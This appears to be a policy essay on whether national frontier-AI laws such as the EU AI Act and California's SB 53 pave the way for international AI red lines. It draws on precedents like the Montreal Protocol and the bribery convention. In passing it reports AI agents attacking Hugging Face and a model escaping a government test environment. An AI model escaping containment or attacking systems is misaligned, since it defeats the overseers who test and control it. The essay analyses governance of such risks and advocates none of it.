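Sharing incident reports between rivals is harder still. A useful report might explain how agents broke out of a test environment or which flaw in widely used software they exploited, and an adversary could use either. China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. American officials would hesitate to send that ministry a detailed account of what those models can do, and Chinese officials would hesitate to share such details about their own models. The two governments might still exchange methods for testing models' biological knowledge, or warnings that leave out technical details.

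Each side would also have to work out which institution to contact in the other country. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither country has an institution that clearly controls the evaluation of frontier models. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and networks have a stake in it.

### What the rules leave out

The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's act has a similar exemption. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a US state could not regulate a federal agency directly in any case. China's measures on generative AI cover services to the public. None of these laws would stop two armies from giving AI agents control of weapons that could start a war by mistake. This is a serious omission, because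 the Global Call's examples of red lines include AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons, which only governments have.

Narayan points out that frontier developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from such a model. California's SB 53 goes further than the other laws here because it requires a developer's framework to address internal use. China's 2023 measures exclude research and development. South Korea's act applies to those who provide AI or services that use it, so it probably does not cover a model used only inside the company that built it. The EU Code includes commitments on development, but the underlying duties in the AI Act apply once a developer places a model on the market.

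The US states exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from having to publish a framework. According to CSIS, some legislators tried to cover cheaper models after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train. New York's original bill would have covered distilled models (smaller models trained on the output of larger ones) if their computing cost at least $5 million, but the final act dropped this. A Michigan bill would still cover a model that cost more than $5 million if its developer had spent over $100 million on such models in a year. The EU has the most flexible rule because it can designate a dangerous model below its compute threshold.

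A country can forbid a foreign company to offer a downloadable model, but residents may already have the weights. The Straits Times notes that users can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment in August 2026. Banning these models would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face used a downloadable Chinese model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

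The developer's home government is better placed to intervene because it can act before anyone publishes the weights. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' online use of models running on the developer's own servers. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

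China would thus have a checkpoint at the stage where other countries have none. But it designed the controls to protect its security and its position against the United States. Nothing in these reports suggests that officials will refuse to register a model because it could help a foreign terrorist. A government has much more reason to keep its best technology from rivals than to protect their citizens.

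Better national laws could close some of these gaps, for example by covering internal models properly or lowering the revenue threshold. But a legislature cannot so easily bind another country's army or make another government check models on its behalf.

### What a treaty could add

A treaty places obligations on states, while national AI laws regulate companies. The government that writes such a law can exempt its own agencies, or change the law if an exemption turns out to be too narrow. A treaty could forbid governments to use AI for certain purposes and give the other members a right to complain if one did. Some ideas for such a treaty come from China. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to China's internet regulator, proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive areas involving missiles and weapons of mass destruction, according to *AI Safety in China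 #24*. It also suggested international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models.

Verification is harder to achieve through national law alone. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's test results, but it cannot show Chinese officials that the results are genuine, and no Chinese regulator has to show the EU anything. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, casts doubt on whether China could have an independent regulator at all, because a one-party state has no reason to let an agency obstruct powerful officials and the businesses they support. Foreigners would therefore learn little from a strict Chinese law. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt American law as well, given how hard the White House has tried to remove the states' rules.

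A treaty could let members inspect each other's data centres, or create an international body to do so. For inspections to work, states would have to agree to admit inspectors to some of their most secret facilities, and the inspectors would need a reliable way to tell a prohibited training run from a permitted one. A treaty without inspections would leave each state relying on the others' word, much as parallel national laws do.

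Countries want verification so they can be sure that others are following the same rules. Companies have a similar problem. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* describes a hypothetical company that spends six months on safety tests and loses customers to a rival that spends three. The company then cuts its own tests to three months, and before long both are down to one. A state can stop this by requiring both to test for six months, although New York's final act sets no minimum. No authority has the same power over two countries.

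### Two countries deciding whether to hold back

Suppose countries A and B can each either ban the training of a dangerously capable kind of model or let its developers go ahead. In this table the numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each country:

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

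If A is sure that B will hold back, A should hold back too, because 4 is better than 3. If A is sure that B will go ahead, A should go ahead too, because 2 is better than 0. The same is true for B. So both countries can go ahead and get 2 each, even though both would prefer to hold back and get 4 each.

A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A does better by holding back only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, so *p* must be more than two-thirds. If A thinks B is equally likely to hold back or go ahead, A goes ahead.

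National laws can raise *p*. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that American leaders will not take Chinese statements about AI safety seriously while China's companies disclose so little, but that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 might help bring the United States back to negotiations. That is plausible, since China would have to give something up to pass such a law. But SB 53 does not require anyone to hold back, so a Chinese copy would be evidence of good intentions but not of restraint. Even matching bans might leave *p* below two-thirds if A suspected that B enforced its ban loosely or had exempted its army, so both sides would benefit a good deal from inspectors who could check.

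Assurance would not be enough if a government thought that having the only such model was better than mutual restraint. If the 3s in the table were 5s, each country would do better by going ahead whatever the other did, and a treaty would need penalties as well. If the other members could impose a loss of 2 on a cheat, and caught cheats with probability *d*, cheating against a country that held back would be worth 5 − 2*d* on average. That is less than the 4 from mutual restraint only if *d* is more than one half. A country could also threaten a rival with tariffs or export controls without a treaty, but the rival would have to know which conduct would trigger them, and the two would still need a way to find out whether it had happened.

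## When national law came before an international regime

Matching national laws might help bring about a treaty even if they cannot do everything a treaty does. Six earlier cases give some evidence. In four of them, a US rule preceded an international agreement by between 19 months and 20 years. In the other two, rules on human cloning and genetic engineering spread to many countries without producing a binding global treaty.

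| National rule | International result | Interval | How the international rule compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ban on most CFC aerosols, March 1978 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 9½ years | Covered all uses, but at first required a cut, not a ban |
| US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, December 1977 | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, December 1997 | 20 years | Similar on paper, weaker in most countries' practice |
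| US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | 2 years and 5 months | Similar, but without inspections |
| US double-hull rule for oil tankers, August 1990 | MARPOL amendments, March 1992 | 19 months | Looser on new ships, stricter on some old ones |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning, from 1990 | UN declaration, March 2005 | No binding global rule | Broader in its wording, but not binding |
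| US guidelines on recombinant DNA, June 1976 | Similar guidelines in other countries | No treaty | No international rule to compare |

### Aerosols and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1978 three US agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential aerosols. Aerosols had accounted for more than half of US CFC consumption, and the ban cut aerosol use of CFCs by about 95%, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1993).

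The ban was fairly easy to accept because CFC sprays had cheaper alternatives. Products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, according to a release from the US consumer safety agency, the CPSC (1977). Many companies moved away from CFCs before the law required it. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

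DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, fought the restrictions and lost. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), European governments rejected the American approach, so European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. The American producers were left with too many factories, and their prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. For nine years, then, the ban mainly moved production to Europe. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the restrictions to other uses, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist.

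In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont dropped its opposition to limits on CFCs and came out in favour of an international one. Its scientists had calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. A DuPont manager and the head of the industry alliance also believed that strict US regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first.

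The company also had commercial reasons. The substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and few competitors could make them. But customers would not buy them while CFCs were available, so only governments could create the market. A stricter law in the United States alone would have put American producers at a disadvantage again. A treaty would also bind the Europeans, and it was likely to be milder than the complete phase-out within a decade that the EPA wanted.

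DuPont later told Congress that science drove its 1988 decision to stop making CFCs. Others have suggested that its patents were expiring, which DuPont officials denied to Maxwell and Briscoe. The company's research spending suggests that regulation mattered a good deal. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, it spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. In between, it withdrew funding when new rules looked unlikely. But the scientific case also looked weaker then, so the timing cannot fully separate the two motives.

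European producers suspected that DuPont already had a substitute and at first accepted a limit only if output could keep growing. They changed their position partly because they too could profit from substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. The signatories promised to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

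In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. Falkner argues that companies' decisions about technology did much to determine how quickly the controls tightened. DuPont could not control all of those decisions. Electronics manufacturers, for example, switched from a CFC solvent to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, before DuPont could sell them a new chemical.

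### Bribery of foreign officials

In 1977, after the Watergate investigations, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. American exporters complained that their foreign competitors could still bribe. *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012) reports that about half the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. In 1979 a White House task force estimated that the law cost the United States $1 billion a year in lost trade.

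Bribery resembles the harder version of the two-country example above, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. A company that bribes wins contracts from honest rivals and avoids losing them to dishonest ones. Yet the companies would be better off if none of them bribed, because they would save the money.

Business groups spent a decade trying to weaken the act. Gutterman argues that they mostly failed because, after Watergate, no politician wanted to defend bribery in public. Congress made modest changes in 1988 and told the president to seek an agreement at the OECD. The business groups then stopped trying to loosen the American rule and tried to bind their competitors too. In 1998 the chief executives of 35 large companies, including DuPont, urged the Senate to ratify the resulting convention quickly.

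The US government had been trying to get such an agreement since the 1970s. According to *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017), negotiations at the United Nations failed because of the Cold War and a dispute over whether all payments to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Trade negotiators from other countries did not accept that corruption was a trade issue. The OECD was a better forum because its members included most big exporters.

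Other governments came to support a treaty mainly for reasons unrelated to the American statute. Economists had once tolerated bribery as a way round rigid bureaucracies, but by the 1990s they had evidence that it damaged development. The World Bank began to treat bribery as an economic problem in 1996. Britain, France and Germany, which had resisted a treaty, faced corruption scandals at home. The anti-corruption group Transparency International and the International Chamber of Commerce lobbied for a treaty. Abbott and Snidal (2002) conclude in *Values and Interests* that neither moral beliefs nor material interests alone can explain such an agreement.

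The Convention required its members to criminalise the bribery of foreign officials. It went beyond the FCPA in some respects, so Congress had to extend the American law to foreigners who acted inside the United States and to bribes for officials of international organisations. But the FCPA also covers payments to foreign political parties and candidates, which the Convention does not require members to ban. The larger difference was that many members did little to enforce their new laws.

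The treaty led the United States to enforce the law that had inspired it much more often. US authorities brought 40 cases in the 20 years to 1996, and 428 in the next 20. Brewster argues that officials had deliberately enforced the act lightly to spare American exporters. Once other governments had accepted the principle, American prosecutors could pursue foreign companies too, and seven of the ten largest penalties up to 2016 fell on them. The treaty does not explain the whole increase, because a 2002 law on corporate fraud gave prosecutors further tools, but the increase began before that law.

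Spahn, in *Implementing Global Anti-Bribery Norms*, calls the spread of the FCPA's values very successful and notes that 165 countries had joined a UN convention against corruption by 2012. Lady (2022) thinks the American campaign against bribery is bound to fail when it conflicts with national interests in the largest deals. President Trump's decision in February 2025 to tell prosecutors to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days supports that view. He thought the law put American companies at a disadvantage, a complaint American exporters had also made in 1979.

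### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research on them to defence. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also had a practical reason. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States lost little by giving them up.

Nixon's decision was a policy that a later president could have reversed. Britain had already proposed a treaty text in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles on the day of his announcement. The main obstacle was the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention 13 months later. The American renunciation probably helped by showing that a leading military power was willing to disarm,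 but how much this influenced Soviet leaders is hard to know.

The Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but allows defensive work. Members must give notice before leaving, so in that respect it is firmer than Nixon's policy. But it has no inspectors, and governments agreed on it quickly partly because none of them had to open their laboratories. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. The Soviet government secretly enlarged its own programme after signing, as Russia acknowledged in 1992.

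The US Congress did not pass a criminal statute against biological weapons until 1990, 15 years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force.

### Double hulls for oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded the next year with the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea. The act also set a timetable for excluding older single-hull tankers.

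Other countries could not easily ignore this rule, because the United States accounted for about 30% of the world's seaborne oil movements, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). A tanker that could not enter American ports would be less useful to its owner. Governments also already had an institution through which they could act, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and a treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL. The United States proposed an international double-hull requirement in November 1990, and the IMO adopted one on 6 March 1992, according to a report from the National Academies Press.

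The procedure for amending MARPOL made this faster. An amendment enters into force unless more than a third of members object by a deadline, so it doesn't have to wait for each government to ratify it. The Maritime Reporter (1992) explained that the double-hull amendments would take effect under this procedure in July 1993.

The international rule was looser than the American one for new ships. It accepted other designs that gave at least equal protection, and its cutoff date for new orders was three years later. It was stricter for some old ships. MARPOL required large single-hull tankers to convert or retire at the age of 30, wherever they sailed. The American law would bar many single-hull tankers from American waters starting in 2010, or in 2015 if they unloaded offshore or at a deepwater port, but they could keep trading elsewhere.

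The United States supported the principles but did not accept these amendments, because they differed from its own law in technical ways. MarineLink reported that in February 2002 the United States told the IMO that neither these amendments nor a later set from 2001 would bind it without its specific approval. It was therefore still outside the international rule it had pushed for ten years earlier.

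Replacing the world's single-hull fleet with double hulls would cost about $30 billion more than building and running similar single-hull ships for 20 years, which the National Research Council put at about 10 cents per barrel of oil. Its report also found that more than half of the smaller double-hull tankers had undivided cargo tanks, and that these would spill on average about twice as much in an accident as tankers with divided tanks. The tankers with undivided tanks complied with the design rules, which experts had originally written for single hulls. Governments had copied the double-hull requirement into international rules before any country had much experience of it.

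### Human reproductive cloning

Reproductive cloning means creating a baby who is genetically identical to an existing person. Germany banned it in 1990, Japan in 2000 and Britain in 2001, and almost no government defended it. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty banning it.

The negotiations failed over research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain cells and do not implant it. National laws differed on this practice. Britain allowed it under licence, while Germany did not. The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries would accept only a treaty that banned both reproductive and research cloning, and countries that permitted the research refused. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

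In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", leaving each government to decide which forms those are. Britain voted against it and continued to license research. The United States had argued for the widest ban but had no federal law against even reproductive cloning, because the Senate never passed the bills the House approved.

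Some European states accepted a binding ban on human cloning through a 1998 Council of Europe protocol, but neither Britain nor Germany has joined it. Near-universal opposition to reproductive cloning was not enough for a global treaty, because negotiators tied that prohibition to a second one that they disagreed about.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with it because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most work could resume with suitable precautions.

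The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned experiments to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and required some experiments to use weakened bacteria. They forbade a few experiments, such as deliberately releasing the altered organisms into the environment. Laboratories that ignored the guidelines could lose their NIH funding, but the guidelines did not cover private companies, and bills in Congress to include them failed.

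Other governments needed rules too, and several, including West Germany and Japan, based their guidelines on those the NIH had already written. Britain set up a separate advisory group with a somewhat different system. Scientists had good reason to accept such rules because they wanted to work with foreign colleagues and avoid harsher laws at home.

No treaty followed, and the lack of one did little harm. Experiments turned out to be safer than many researchers had feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Other countries could relax theirs too without renegotiating anything, whereas a treaty from 1976 might have kept the stricter rules in place for years. Guidelines were enough partly because the danger was small. If a single careless laboratory could have started a pandemic, the lack of rules in some countries would have mattered far more.

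### How national rules became international

Four mechanisms recur in these cases, though none was present in all of the successful ones:

| Case | Regulated companies wanted rivals bound | A text to copy | Access to a large market | A cheap substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | Yes, from 1986 | Little, because the Protocol took a different approach | Yes, through limits on trade with non-members | Yes for sprays; dearer for refrigerators, but a small part of their price |
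| Foreign bribery | Yes, from the 1990s | Yes | Mostly after the treaty | No |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes, a British draft | No | Yes, for states with nuclear weapons |
| Oil tankers | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, at about 10 cents a barrel |
| Human cloning | No | Several, which conflicted | No | Not needed for reproductive cloning; disputed for research |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Only through research funding | Yes, weakened bacteria |

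DuPont and the American exporters both fought regulation for years and backed a treaty binding their rivals only after they had failed to escape the national rule. A national law is therefore more likely to create support for a treaty if it is costly to companies and hard to repeal. SB 53 costs developers very little compared with the fifth of the world market that American CFC producers lost.

Having a national text to copy saves negotiators time but does not persuade them to agree. The NIH guidelines were the most detailed text in the table and led to no treaty. The cloning negotiators had several national laws to choose from and still did not agree on a treaty. Others may also adopt a text before it has been well tested, as they did with the tanker rules.

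Market access worked best as leverage over tankers, because officials can inspect a ship when it enters port. In bribery cases, the American market gave prosecutors power over foreign companies that sold shares there, but they rarely used that power until the Convention existed. Market access, like the Brussels effect, is likely to be weaker for AI models.

Some proposed red lines for AI prohibit uses that countries can easily replace. For example, a country that keeps nuclear launch decisions with human officers continues an existing practice. Giving up a highly capable model would be harder, because no other product would provide the same help with research or intelligence work. A ban on such models would be more like the ban on bribery, which took 20 years, than the ban on CFC sprays.

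Alarming events also helped in several cases. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to the American tanker law, the discovery of the ozone hole revived a stalled debate, and scandals weakened European resistance to the bribery treaty. When these events drew public attention, existing rules gave governments something to build on, although no national rule had caused the events.

### Limits of the comparison

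Six cases cannot show how often national law leads to a treaty. Historians can trace a well-known agreement back to its origins, but nobody keeps a list of national rules that other countries ignored. Suppose 100 national rules dealt with cross-border dangers and ten of them led to treaties. Someone who started with the ten treaties would find a national rule behind each one, but would miss the 90 rules that produced no treaty. The two failures here are not typical either, because they became well known through international debate between governments.

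The cases also do not show what would have happened without the national rule. The discovery of the ozone hole might have led to a treaty even if Americans had still been using CFC sprays. Given DuPont's losses, the earlier ban probably mattered, but without it a larger American industry might have resisted a treaty for longer, or might have seen the same profit in substitutes.

The intervals are an equally rough guide. If an AI agreement followed the signing of SB 53 in September 2025 by the shortest interval, the one for tankers, it would come in April 2027, and if it took the 20 years that bribery did, it would come in 2045. Tankers were already covered by a treaty with a fast amendment procedure, and AI has no equivalent. A delay like the one over bribery would be far more harmful if models continued to improve at close to their present speed.

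The largest difference is who set the rules. In the four successful cases, a government had decided what to give up or forbid: a propellant, a payment, a weapon or a type of ship. SB 53 leaves the comparable decision to the developer. Negotiators could copy its compute threshold or its list of reportable incidents, but it sets no limit on danger for them to copy.

Letting developers set their own thresholds also weakens their motive to seek a treaty. American exporters could not rewrite the FCPA, so they tried to extend it to their competitors. A developer can loosen its own threshold instead, though it might still prefer a treaty.

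The comparison works better for rules that governments write themselves. The EU's prohibitions resemble the ban on CFC sprays, and the halting power in the proposed FRONTIER Act would give American developers a reason to want similar controls on foreign competitors. Recombinant DNA research is the closest match to frontier AI, because its researchers also set the first limits on their own work. But within two years a government agency had taken over deciding which experiments needed which precautions, and no frontier AI law has yet given an agency that job.

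## Step or replacement: the arguments on each side

National AI laws could bring an international prohibition closer, make one less likely, or have no effect. The diplomacy of autumn 2026 gives some support to each view, but direct evidence is scarce because governments, companies and campaigners rarely cite these laws when they argue for or against an international agreement.

### The step argument

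The case for seeing the laws as a step towards international red lines has four premises:

1. The laws produce safety tests, incident reports and officials who understand frontier AI.
2. They cost developers something, so developers want foreign competitors to face similar rules.
3. They provide wording that negotiators can copy.
4. Governments have not agreed on prohibitions largely because they lack these things.

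The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter come closest to making this case. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called the chapter "a starting point for global standards". They expected developers' reports to give the AI Office unique information about how companies manage risk, and urged the office to use it in international forums. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" that will inform later policies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Governor Newsom wrote in his signing statement about California's role in shaping AI policies "beyond our borders".

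None of them predicted a prohibition. The Code's drafters wrote about standards, and a worldwide version of their chapter would still let each developer decide how much risk was acceptable. Singer and his co-authors mostly have future American policy in mind. Newsom stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, so he may have been thinking of other US states. A global standard could itself take the place of red lines. If every country adopted the Code, national law would have been a step towards an international agreement on standards, but a replacement for one on prohibitions.

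Governments can also get tests and trained officials without a frontier AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and briefs the prime minister, but has no regulation to enforce. The Code's drafters cited it as an example for the AI Office because it had used headhunters and unusually high government pay to recruit experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A law adds the power to demand information, but the AI Act requires officials to keep much of that information confidential. The AI Office could therefore share general lessons with other governments more easily than the evidence behind them.

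Leading developers want international rules, as the second premise suggests. On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. There, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed shared tests, a way to verify commitments, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

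But national laws are probably not the main reason. SB 53 is a very small burden on these companies, and they have a stronger motive that would exist without any law, because a developer that stops alone falls behind those that continue. Anthropic gave this reason in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

Yoshua Bengio's career fits the step argument better. After helping to lead the drafting of the Code, he addressed the Security Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. The drafters of that definition could learn from the Code's reporting rules. However, in 2024, before the Code existed, Bengio had already described the Seoul commitments as a step towards an international regime, so his work on the Code did not give him this aim.

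The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said all countries should be free to choose AI technology as they see fit, and warned against forming cliques. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports both speeches, and in its account neither man complains that the world lacks a good test or a draft text. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails at all.

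Better tests will not persuade a government that objects to being bound. But once governments want an agreement, the tests could influence what it contains, much as governments could build on existing rules after the discovery of the ozone hole. This is a weaker claim than saying that national laws bring about the agreement.

### The replacement argument

The opposite case can also be set out in four premises:

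1. Governments act on the dangers of AI mainly because the public demands it.
2. A national law satisfies much of that demand, even if it prohibits very little.
3. The present laws establish that developers set the limits, so an agreement in which states set them looks like a break with accepted practice.
4. A government with its own law can cite it as a reason to decline a treaty.

Critics of the laws have mostly complained that they are weak, not that they replace international prohibitions. Among government statements, Kratsios's remarks to the Security Council come closest to the replacement argument, though he recommended replacement rather than warning of it. He said that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol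 mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

Kratsios did not cite any law. Congress had not passed one on frontier AI, and President Trump had been trying for months to remove the states' laws. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through the Justice Department (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). In June, a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, had urged governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" and to form partnerships among free-market economies, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The administration evidently did not need a national law as an excuse to decline a treaty.

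There is also little sign that the laws have satisfied public demand. By September 2026, SB 53 had been in force for almost nine months and the EU's duties for more than a year. Yet *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, compared with only five delegations raising it four years earlier. The attack on Hugging Face in July and other incidents drew attention to AI, so demand might have been even higher without the laws, but any calming effect they had was too small to notice.

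The premise about who sets the limits is stronger. All the US state laws leave capability thresholds to developers, and a rule that companies have followed for years is harder to replace than a new one. OpenAI still sets its own thresholds, even though Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". An executive risks little by calling for a rule that no government is about to adopt.

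If having a law led governments to turn down international rules, the governments with laws should be the reluctant ones. The clearest cases do not fit that pattern:

| | Backs international rules for frontier AI | Rejects them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has binding duties for frontier developers | Finland, France, the Netherlands | No clear example |
| Has no frontier AI law of its own | United Kingdom | US federal government |

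South Korea, which has binding duties, did not sign the declaration that the four European governments in the table signed in November, but this does not show that it rejects international rules. The table is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the three governments in its first cell share one law, the AI Act. It mainly shows that a government can have such a law and still seek an international agreement, as France has done.

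### The case that the two are independent

On the third view, national laws and international red lines address different problems:

1. National AI laws regulate companies, while a treaty regulates states.
2. Governments accept these duties for different reasons. They regulate companies because of pressure at home, and accept limits on themselves because of what they expect from rivals.
3. Progress on one therefore has no regular effect on the other.

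This view has no obvious advocate, but the Center on International Cooperation describes AI diplomacy in a way that fits it. It says governments are working through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and new UN processes for all countries. The deal with China is the best example, because the United States made it while rejecting global governance and without a federal law on reporting frontier AI incidents to build on.

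However, the division between companies and states does not hold for many of the proposed red lines. Companies build most of the models that a ban on self-copying without permission would cover, so a state that accepted the ban would need a law, a regulator and a test to impose it on its companies. The division does hold for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because only governments have such weapons.

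Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would affect both governments and developers. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons, with or without AI. A new agreement would therefore add most by specifying what governments must require of developers, which is what the national laws address. Experience with SB 53 or the Code would be useful for this red line but nearly irrelevant to one on nuclear launch. National laws could therefore be a step towards some red lines and have no bearing on others.

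### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which governments and AI companies signed what he called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The next day, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

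Many of the signatories' promises resemble duties in national law or in the Code:

| Promise in Paris | Closest earlier rule | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | SB 53's transparency reports | No penalty for breaking the promise |
| Developers support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Outside testing under the EU Code | No process for deciding when a company may go without it |
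| Developers can shut down models under their control, even during training | The shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Voluntary |
| Signatories work to share warnings of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents and of earlier danger signs | SB 53's incident reports | Not limited to incidents that cause injury |
| Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | SB 53's and SB 315's whistleblower rules | Open to people other than employees |

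The overlap partly supports the claim that national laws supply material for an agreement. But the signatories credit other efforts with laying the groundwork, including the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Security Council meeting, and name no national law. The shutdown promise also most closely resembles a duty that California never enacted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics had called that duty technically infeasible. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily promised something similar.

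One clause in the declaration could support either the step or the replacement argument. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. A country without such an authority would have to create one for the clause to have any effect, so the declaration could spread national regulation that a later treaty could use. But the clause also leaves the content of the standards to each country. An authority may recognise standards it did not write, so a government could recognise its developers' own frameworks. The developers would then set the limits under an international declaration, much as they do under SB 53.

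Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, thinks it is too weak to be effective. CeSIA helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose organisers had hoped that a group of willing states would open talks on a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In Paris, willing states issued a joint statement that contained no prohibitions and no invitation to negotiate any.

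### The UN call and the Manchester Compact

In his September speech to the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. On 23 November he gave countries a year to develop one with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A risk management framework could include prohibitions, but the term comes from company policies and the laws based on them. A government could answer the call by proposing common rules on testing and reporting without accepting any red lines.

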